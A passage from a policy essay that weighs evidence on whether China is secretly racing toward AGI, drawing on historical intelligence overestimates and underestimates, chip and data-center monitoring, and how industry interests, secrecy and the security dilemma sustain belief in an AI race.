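Suppose a Chinese company releases a model six months after an American company released one equally good. If the Americans had kept theirs private for three months and the Chinese for one, the real lead was eight months. If the Americans had waited one month and the Chinese six, the lead was only one month.

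A Chinese startup is less likely to hold back its best model for long, because it would lose customers and investors if it waited half a year. A state laboratory or an army would not have that problem and might never publish anything.

### The secret machine in Shenzhen

For years, China hid its work on a prototype machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML has mastered this technique, and it has never sold such a machine to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that former ASML engineers had built the prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen by early 2025. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

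The project's managers went to great lengths to keep it secret. One veteran engineer received an identification card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei, which coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across the country, keeps its teams apart so they don't know what the others are doing. Its semiconductor staff often sleep at work and may not go home during the week. The Manhattan Project comparison came from anonymous sources whom Reuters described only as people with knowledge of the project.

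In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about machines that a factory could use. ASML took 18 years to go from a first prototype to commercial chips. The Chinese government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. A 2026 report carried by Euronext still put the machine years from production. But anyone who took the lack of news in mid-2025 as proof that China had no prototype would have been wrong.

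The project did leave traces. From 2019, Chinese officials offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. A team led by ASML's former head of light source technology filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light in 18 months. A state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and Chinese auction sites sold old ASML equipment. These traces showed that China was trying to build such a machine, but Reuters needed people who knew about the project to find out how far it had got.

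Beijing never hid its wish to make its own chips, only its progress. With AGI, outsiders can measure much of the progress, but Beijing might hide an order to begin an all-out effort to build it. Such an order could leave fewer traces than the lithography project did, since the effort would not need second-hand Dutch machines.

The example of Allied searches allowed for a 10% chance that a crash program was hidden too well to find. Given the Shenzhen case, that figure looks reasonable, though it may be too low for a single laboratory. Still, the Shenzhen prototype became public within a year of its completion, and about six years after the government initiative behind it began.

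### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. After Germany invaded in 1941, most Soviet physicists moved to other war work and nuclear research stopped. Flyorov trained as an air force engineer but kept trying to get the research restarted.

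In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that nobody abroad was citing his discovery. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that he then found nobody was publishing on nuclear fission at all, and concluded that the Americans must have a secret program. In April he wrote to Stalin. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work.

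His inference was good because he knew what should have been in the journals. Fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics, and his own result should have drawn replies. Innocent explanations were possible but fit less well. American physicists might have moved to other war work, as the Soviets had, but a general shift should have reduced publication in the rest of physics too. The science bookseller Ptak points out that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler gave Americans a good reason not to answer a Soviet paper, but a snub would not have stopped them from publishing their own work on fission.

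The missing papers showed that the Americans were hiding something, but not how large their program was. Otto Hahn, in captivity at Farm Hall, remarked that British and American journals had printed nothing on uranium fission since January 1940. If he remembered correctly, the gap began more than a year and a half before Roosevelt approved a serious program. Someone who drew Flyorov's conclusion in the summer of 1940 would have been right about the secrecy, but the Americans did not yet have a crash program.

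German scientists could have noticed the same gap, since many of their former colleagues had gone to the other side, but they seem to have drawn no conclusions from it. In February 1945, a radio station that the FBI secretly controlled received questions from Germany about American uranium work, including where the Americans made heavy water and how they protected laboratory staff from neutrons. The questioner didn't ask about separating uranium and evidently didn't know that huge graphite reactors were already running at Hanford. The Germans missed the Manhattan Project even though it was one of the largest industrial efforts of the war and they were its main target. In Wellerstein's account, they were so sure of their own lead that they saw little reason to check.

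Flyorov's warning may not have achieved much either. Nobody knows whether Stalin read the letter, and a New York Review of Books review of historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* expresses doubt that it would have been enough by itself. Soviet spies had already sent Moscow a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. The report arrived in October 1941 and nobody acted on it, Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 and a crash program only after Hiroshima.

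Groves understood that saying nothing could give the project away. His biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, says the Americans caught some German agents in 1944 and decided to send a false report to Berlin through them. Groves's security staff wanted to report that nobody in America was working on atomic energy. He overruled them and had the report describe minor work by people at certain universities who had nothing to do with the project. He thought the Germans would find a small effort easier to believe than none. A government that knows its rivals are watching for missing papers could similarly let its researchers publish their second-best work.

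Wellerstein replied that a well-organized German service would have asked where Enrico Fermi was. Famous scientists are hard to replace with invented ones, and their movements can reveal a program before its factories do. According to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, word reached Washington four days after Hiroshima that the German Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, who had discovered a way to separate isotopes, had flown to Moscow four weeks before. A prominent chemist was waiting in a Soviet camp with 18 fellow workers. The aliases in Shenzhen guarded against this kind of tracking.

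An analyst could apply Flyorov's method to AI by listing the leading researchers in China and their subjects now, while they are still publishing. If papers on one subject, such as training a single model across several distant data centers, later stopped while the rest of the field kept publishing, that would suggest secret work. A fall in the total number of papers would be much weaker evidence.

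### Signs of closing in China and the United States

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export controls. The AI technologies include models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover restricted models that companies deploy abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

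For now, outsiders keep everything they can already download, and they can go on testing new models online. But the exemption covers only what is already public, and even a simple license gives officials a chance to stop a release. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks since June about foreign access to the best Chinese models. The options range from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and officials have not decided. If a lab that has always published its best model were refused a license for the next one, outsiders would lose some of their best evidence and have some reason to think that Beijing had started to see such models as strategic secrets.

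According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also ban outright any export of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, or of agents that serve national defense, core government work or key information infrastructure. Officials evidently have such systems or expect to have them. Any large government would protect them, so the ban is weak evidence of a crash program, but it is a reminder that there is much foreign testers will never see.

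American companies have become more secretive too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described in detail two new attacks that researchers had found with one of the company's models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

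There is a good reason for the difference. The July attacks did not affect any system in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the Financial Times that the new findings concern algorithms people rely on now, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until people have had time to fix it, so an analyst in Beijing should treat the missing details as weak evidence of an American crash program. He might worry more about two leading companies agreeing with their government on what to keep secret.

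People's response to the secret also revealed that it existed. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics. The two companies brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Even without the joint statement, an outsider could have guessed from the hurry that someone had found something. A sudden rush in China to replace a widely used security system would deserve attention for the same reason.

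Limits on researchers' travel are harder to interpret. A government might impose them to protect a secret program, or because it fears that foreign companies will recruit its experts or foreign police will arrest them. The limits would be stronger evidence of a secret program if they applied to one small group whose members had also stopped publishing.

### Chips, power and data centers

A crash program's growth used to reveal it. Holloway estimates that the Soviet bomb project had about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000, half of them looking for uranium or mining it. An AI program could grow mainly by adding chips and would need few new people, perhaps even fewer now that AI agents write much of the code.

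The chips need electricity, but national power figures would not reveal them. A secret cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, would need 140 megawatts. China generates roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 1,140 gigawatts, so the cluster would use about 0.01% of that. A cluster ten times larger would use about 0.1%. Oak Ridge used close to 1% of American electricity, yet Bush's search for unusual power supplies in Germany had been hopeless.

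Satellite photographs are more useful, because a large data center needs a big building, a substation and a great deal of cooling equipment, which would be difficult to hide. A secret program could much more easily conceal what the data center is for, since China has many commercial data centers and the program could rent space in several or take over an existing one. Analysts would then need informants, intercepted messages or company records to find out who was using the computers.

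Counting chips gets around part of this problem. Only a few companies can make advanced ones, so analysts can estimate how many China has and compare the total with what known companies use. The difference is the most that a secret program could have. Suppose they estimate that China has the equivalent of two million advanced chips, but could be wrong by 10% either way. Then 200,000 chips could be missing without anyone noticing, enough for two of the clusters described above. (These figures are invented.)

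Smuggling and foreign subsidiaries widen the margin. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* describes American guidance meant to stop Chinese AI companies from getting advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad, and experts' continuing worries about front companies. China's own chip industry makes counting chips even harder, because American officials can ask Nvidia what it sold but can't ask Huawei. If the Shenzhen machine eventually works, China will be able to make the best chips without any foreign supplier keeping a record, which will weaken the most reliable physical evidence about its AI programs.

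*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes research on mechanisms built into chips that could help verify that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. These might work for chips that China still buys from abroad, but using them in Chinese-made chips would require Beijing's consent. The paper also proposes a division to track adversaries' progress, which would have to rely on less direct evidence until such mechanisms were in place.

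A secret Chinese program with more computing power than all the country's leading companies would be very hard to hide, because it would need several enormous sites and so many scarce chips that the companies would visibly slow down. A program about the size of one company's could probably stay hidden for a year or two, especially if it used existing data centers. It would have far less computing power than the largest American labs, so it could overtake them only with much better algorithms, which satellite images would not reveal.

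## Past scares about a rival's weapons: how often they were right

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' weapons. Anyone who favored a race could counter the German case with the Soviet atomic test of 1949, which came years before most American experts expected it. Many of the American estimates are now public, so we can see what analysts forecast and why.

### The bomber gap

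At an air display in Moscow in 1955, the Soviet Union flew formation after formation of its new Bison heavy bomber past the stand, probably using the same ten planes each time. They may have been the only ten in existence. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought the Soviet Union had at least 20 ready to fly. Since some planes are always out of service, that implied a total of up to 40.

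The following March, American intelligence agencies forecast that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, another heavy bomber. They warned that their evidence was incomplete and that the forecast was based partly on what Soviet leaders would probably think they needed. Garthoff reports in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

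The first correction came from U-2 spy planes, which photographed nine Soviet bomber bases in July 1956. The photographs showed no Bison bombers at any of them, although the US Air Force had claimed there were almost 100. CIA analysts also studied the aircraft factories, and by 1958 they had made the forecasts nearly accurate.

American analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a long-range bomber fleet like the American one. Garthoff calls this assumption mirror-imaging. It also led the analysts to underestimate the number of Soviet medium bombers, which were suited to targets in Europe and Asia. They expected about 700, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Americans cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, while Soviet commanders worried about enemy bases near their borders.

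### The missile gap

Until 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. Then the Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. By December the analysts were forecasting 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

In 1960 the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 missiles by mid-1961, the Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure fell in between. Even the lowest figure was far too high. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest figures came from the service most likely to gain from a large threat.

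The analysts could monitor Soviet missile test flights but had very little evidence about production or launch sites. When the tests almost stopped in 1958–59, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and was already going into service. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought the Soviets had run into trouble. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting at the time that his country was mass-producing missiles.

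The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains that the analysts refused to conclude that there were no launch sites just because none had been found. This was reasonable at first, because cameras had covered so little of the country that the search would probably have missed any sites that existed. But the analysts then based their estimates on what Soviet factories could produce and what they thought Soviet leaders ought to want. Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They included them because the missile was too important to leave out.

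Satellites settled the question. The first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). By then they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where launch sites were most likely. The Air Force still estimated about 50.

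The Soviets deployed their first intercontinental missile on only four launchers at one site, according to an October 1963 estimate published by the State Department. They had decided to wait for a smaller and more practical model. That confirms the Soviet figure in the common comparison of four Soviet missiles with about forty American ones. The comparison comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the supposed missile gap and later regretted it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats his claim that the 1961 estimate gave the number as exactly four, but the September text of that estimate does not.

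### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American analysts predicted when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb mainly from how much uranium they thought it could get. Prewar surveys suggested that the country had only poor ore, and Britain and the United States had bought up most of the good ore elsewhere. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the forecast became more precise but less accurate. In 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but by July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. They repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated it again about three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced that the test had taken place.

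The analysts had better evidence but did not trust it. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium. Within weeks, further reports put its shipments to the Soviet Union at 30 tons a month, when the United States made only three to five tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was in producing uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts noticed that the known Soviet ore could not support that much production, and they trusted the ore figures over the calcium reports. But the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals for which the analysts had no direct evidence.

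The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test from its radioactive traces. Four years later, the Soviets surprised the Americans again. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that they tested their first thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the United States tested its own.

### When analysts overcorrected

After the missile gap turned out to be false, the analysts began to underestimate Soviet missile numbers. In 1964 they forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, which had been the most alarmed in 1961, expected only 600 to 900. According to Garthoff, the analysts of the mid-1960s assumed that Soviet leaders wanted just enough missiles to deter an attack. When the Soviets built more, a new alarm about the quality of the missiles followed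 in the 1970s.

Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, compares American, British and West German intelligence assessments of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programs. In 1969 British intelligence promised its government six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale one underground. No such warning came before India exploded a device underground in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Western analysts had assumed that India would not break its supply agreements. Afterwards they portrayed India as keener on nuclear weapons than it was, which Bollfrass thinks was partly to make up for having missed the test.

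The most harmful overcorrection was in Iraq, and it followed an underestimate. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors found a secret nuclear program much larger than Western governments had suspected. Analysts looking for modern equipment had missed one of its methods for enriching uranium, electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and later abandoned as inefficient.

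American analysts knew by then that Iraq could hide a large program, and they were slow to believe that it had stopped. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Inspectors returned that November and worked for nearly four months without finding these weapons, but the United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no significant stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. Iraq had created some of the misleading evidence itself by being deliberately vague about its weapons, probably to deter Iran.

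### The Soviet biological weapons program

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, and the United States later destroyed its stocks. Both superpowers signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, which employed tens of thousands of people.

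Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviets had no way to check that the American program had ended. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and American companies and universities kept doing biological research that could have hidden a weapons program. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet program, visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. By his own account, he realized only then that there was no American program.

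Western governments underestimated the Soviet Union's biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West did not learn the scale of the program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Satellites were of little help because factories and laboratories for biological weapons look much like those that make vaccines.

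| Case | Error | What analysts misjudged | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1942–44 | Too high | Intent | Captured papers |
| Bomber gap | Too high | Intent, and so numbers | Photographs of bases and factories |
| Missile gap | Too high | Intent, and so numbers | Satellites and a spy |
| American biological weapons, as seen from Moscow | Too high | Intent | A visit in 1991 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Too high | Intent and existing stocks | A search after the invasion |
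| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Too low | Timing | Radioactive traces of the test |
| Soviet missiles in the 1960s | Too low | Intent, and so numbers | Yearly counts of launchers |
| Iraq before 1991 | Too low | Scale and method | Inspectors |
| Soviet biological weapons | Too low | Scale | A defector |

### Why the list gives no base rate

Five of these nine errors are overestimates. The list includes only errors, so we can't infer from it that a new scare has a five in nine chance of being false. People write books about errors like the missile gap and rarely remember the estimates that were correct.

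Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 scares about rivals' weapons, 80 were justified and 20 were false. If people remember half of the false scares but only one in twenty of the justified ones, they will remember ten false scares and four justified ones. Someone relying on memory would conclude that about 71% of scares were false, when the real figure is 20%.

Researchers who have tried to count more systematically have reached very different results. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, describes a study of 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons, in which the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo found that American intelligence had overestimated nine. But Alex Bollfrass, who also wrote the study of India and Argentina, reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times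 as common as overestimates.

Montgomery-Amo and Bollfrass counted different things. Montgomery-Amo counted countries, starting with those already under suspicion, so his figure leaves out countries that analysts rightly ignored. Bollfrass counted estimates, which may include many judgments about the same country, and many of those may be easy, such as that it will not have a bomb next year. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular alarm is true.

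People also disagree about what counts as an error. In 2017 North Korea tested a much more powerful bomb and missiles of much longer range, sooner than American officials expected. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides* ranks this among the most significant American intelligence failures. In Good Authority, Bollfrass sees it more as a success, since analysts had warned for decades that North Korea would be able to reach the American mainland at about that time. American intelligence on the German bomb can also be judged either way. Jackson notes in *Book Review Roundtable* that Houghton calls the effort "immensely successful" because it established that Germany had no bomb, but in 1942 the same government had been badly wrong. Some records are also mistaken, such as Steury's passing remark, written for the CIA in 2005, that Heisenberg was close to having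 a bomb when American forces captured him.

A warning can also look false afterwards because someone dealt with the threat. In the late 1960s American analysts warned that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for missile defense. The Soviet Union never came close to that number, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defenses, and in 1974 they agreed to allow each side a single site with no more than 100 launchers. We cannot tell from the number of launchers whether the analysts were wrong or the treaty stopped a real build-up.

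Scoring many forecasts together is one way around these problems. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of generals who predict victory. A general who gives himself a 70% chance and loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. But if generals give themselves a 70% chance before each of a hundred battles, they should win about 70 of them if their judgment is good. Nobody can do this for the scares described here, because the analysts mostly used words such as "probably" instead of numbers.

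### What counting can and cannot show

These cases can't establish a base rate, but they do show which kinds of evidence proved reliable. Analysts did best when they could count the weapons or the sites where they would be deployed. In September 1961, working largely from launch sites they could see under construction, they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1963. In October 1963 they counted between 105 and 120 in operation, not including the test range. Four years earlier, when they reasoned from what Soviet industry could do, their forecasts had been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

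Counting launchers in photographs let analysts forecast Soviet numbers only a few years ahead. A launch complex took about two years to build, so the photographs showed what the Soviets had already decided to build. In 1964 analysts knew the current number of launchers quite accurately, but even their highest forecast for 1970 was about half the real total, because it depended on decisions the Soviets made later. A data center under construction gives a similar warning of how much computing power a rival will have.

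Bollfrass finds that stricter international inspections of civilian nuclear sites tended to make intelligence estimates more accurate, because they make secret work much harder to hide. Inspections can still fail. A former Argentine official recalled that his country disguised a secret uranium enrichment plant for a visiting American attaché, who left without learning what it was. No comparable international inspectors visit AI laboratories in China or the United States.

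More information about intentions did not reliably help. In the Indian and Argentine cases, analysts usually described current capabilities correctly but misjudged what the government wanted. Bollfrass also finds that analysts were more likely to overestimate India when they thought it was in an arms race. He finds no such effect for Argentina, so the evidence is thin. Still, it is a reason to take extra care with estimates of Chinese AI, since many of the people making them already believe there is a race.

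The missile gap and the Soviet bomb both show the danger of judging a rival's program by the rival's capacity. In 1957 analysts saw that Soviet factories could build hundreds of missiles and concluded that they would. In 1949 analysts thought the Soviets had too little uranium for an early bomb and dismissed the calcium shipments that suggested otherwise. American analysts could repeat the 1957 mistake with AI by assuming that China will put all the chips it can make into a crash program, or the 1949 mistake by being sure that China has too few chips to catch up.

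## How belief in a race sustains itself

Evidence from spy planes began to correct the belief in a bomber gap within months, but the false alarm about a German bomb lasted nearly three years, and the Soviet belief in a secret American biological weapons program lasted two decades. A lack of evidence explains much of why these beliefs lasted, but people who believe in a race also act in ways that make the belief harder to give up. Some profit from it. Believers also keep secret the facts that could correct it, use it to defeat rules they dislike, and may alarm the rival into starting the program they feared.

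### The people who gain from the fear

Officials who want to know whether a rival is racing have to ask people who understand the technology, and most of those people build it. The builders can expect more money and fewer restrictions if the answer is yes. Compton was in this position in 1942, when he urged faster work on the bomb while running one of the laboratories that would do it. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

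*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. An article in Transformer by one of the paper's authors presents many of the cases, which run from 2017 to 2025 and come from congressional testimony, advertisements and company submissions. It compares what people said about China with what they wanted at the time.

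In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won large Pentagon contracts in these years. The day after attending President Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

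Two people who helped spread the idea of a national project also had a stake in it. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who said China was racing toward AGI, has advised Palantir's chief executive. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

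These cases show who used the argument and what they stood to gain, but not how much difference it made. The Pentagon might have bought the same software without it. The cases don't show bad faith either, and Transformer accepts that some of these people sincerely believe in the threat. The article also partly implicates its own side, because Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for work at two of the research organizations that the article says shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

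In the summer of 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI privately told American intelligence officials that China had an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in the New Yorker (April 2026, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). He said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. When the officials asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several more meetings, and after one of them he promised to send evidence but never did. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program. Altman told the New Yorker that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way.

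He may have heard an exaggerated account of something real. China's State Council published a national AI plan that July that listed general AI among its research subjects, which is far short of a Manhattan Project.

According to the same New Yorker article, OpenAI's leaders also considered getting several governments to compete to fund the company. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said that Greg Brockman, one of its founders, wanted to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma", in which each country would think it dangerous to refuse to pay. OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious.

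Officials can discount a claim that serves the speaker's interests without deciding that the speaker is lying. A company looking for money has a reason to say China has a crash program whether or not it does, so the claim alone should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely the program is. Evidence that others can check might change that estimate, so the officials were right to ask Altman for some.

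### Secrecy and the loss of correction

The officials who heard Altman's claim doubted it, but the public did not learn of it for almost nine years. By then a congressional advisory commission had recommended an American AGI project to race China. When it did, nobody outside the meetings could have pointed out that someone had made a similar claim in 2017 and failed to support it.

Biden's officials also kept part of their reasoning private. *Axios* reporters, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), recalled that the officials talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but said in background conversations that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning. China specialists could have challenged the premise that China might win if the officials had argued for it openly.

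Wartime secrecy also helped sustain belief in the race. When Stimson told congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race, they had no way to find out that Groves thought a German atomic attack unlikely. Secrecy later helped prolong belief in the missile gap in the same way.

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, because publishing them may expose a spy or show the rival what to hide. But secrecy also grows with belief in a race. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make countries more secretive about AI, which would make it harder to debate the risks in public. Each side would also know less about the other, which would make the worst-case assumption harder to disprove.

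People who talk to the rival can correct some mistakes about it, but in a race they come under suspicion. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. The Wire China reports that the international network of AI safety institutes has left out Chinese institutions, and that Washington has put a leading Beijing research academy on a trade blacklist. Chinese scientists at a conference would not reveal a secret program, and some might not know of one. But they could tell American officials how their government talks about AGI, which is what much of the disagreement is about.

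### The race as an argument against rules

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with an appeal to Californians to contact their representatives and a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The main reason he gave was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, so the China argument may not have been decisive.

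For that argument to count against a rule, China has to be racing, the rule has to slow American companies enough to matter, and the delay has to do more harm than the rule prevents. The website's warning assumed all three. The second is fairly easy to check. If the American lead is four to eight months, a test that delayed every release by 30 days would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. That is a real loss, though companies could reduce it by testing while they finished other work.

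The argument can also be used against a regulation whether or not China has adopted it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. At one of them, Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting regulations that China had put in place. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the opposite complaint in 2025, that Biden's executive order on AI had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

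Others accept regulation only if it causes no delay, a condition few rules could meet. In May 2025, Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson, who quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), object that for other technologies, from prescription drugs to cars, governments weigh the benefits of leading against the harms of leaving a market unregulated.

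The race argument does not always win. Industry groups used it in 2025 to support a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) describes the order as a sharp change of position.

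The argument has also been used against people who helped to spread it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In September 2026 he said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman agreed. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports Trump's answer that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's two positions are compatible, since a country with a secure lead can slow down without falling behind. But he could not withdraw the earlier warning once the government had adopted it.

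*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed AI executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. That suspicion is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the same companies' statements about China.

### How a rival's response can make the belief true

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. This can happen even if neither government wants a race. Suppose each can either race or hold back, and each scores the possible outcomes as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

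| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for both governments is that neither races. But if *p* is the probability that the rival will race, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, while racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Racing is better whenever *p* is above one third, so a government that wrongly puts *p* at 50% will race. The rival sees this, concludes that its own *p* is close to 100%, and races too. The mistaken belief has then come true, and both governments get 2 instead of 4.

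The result changes if the winner gains a lasting advantage. If racing alone scores 5 instead of 3, racing is better at every value of *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Brockman reportedly had in mind. A government that believes the winner takes everything will race no matter what its intelligence officers report about the rival. Arbel and Tokson dispute that belief, arguing that AI has no finish line and that knowledge spreads too quickly for a lead to last. They call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it.

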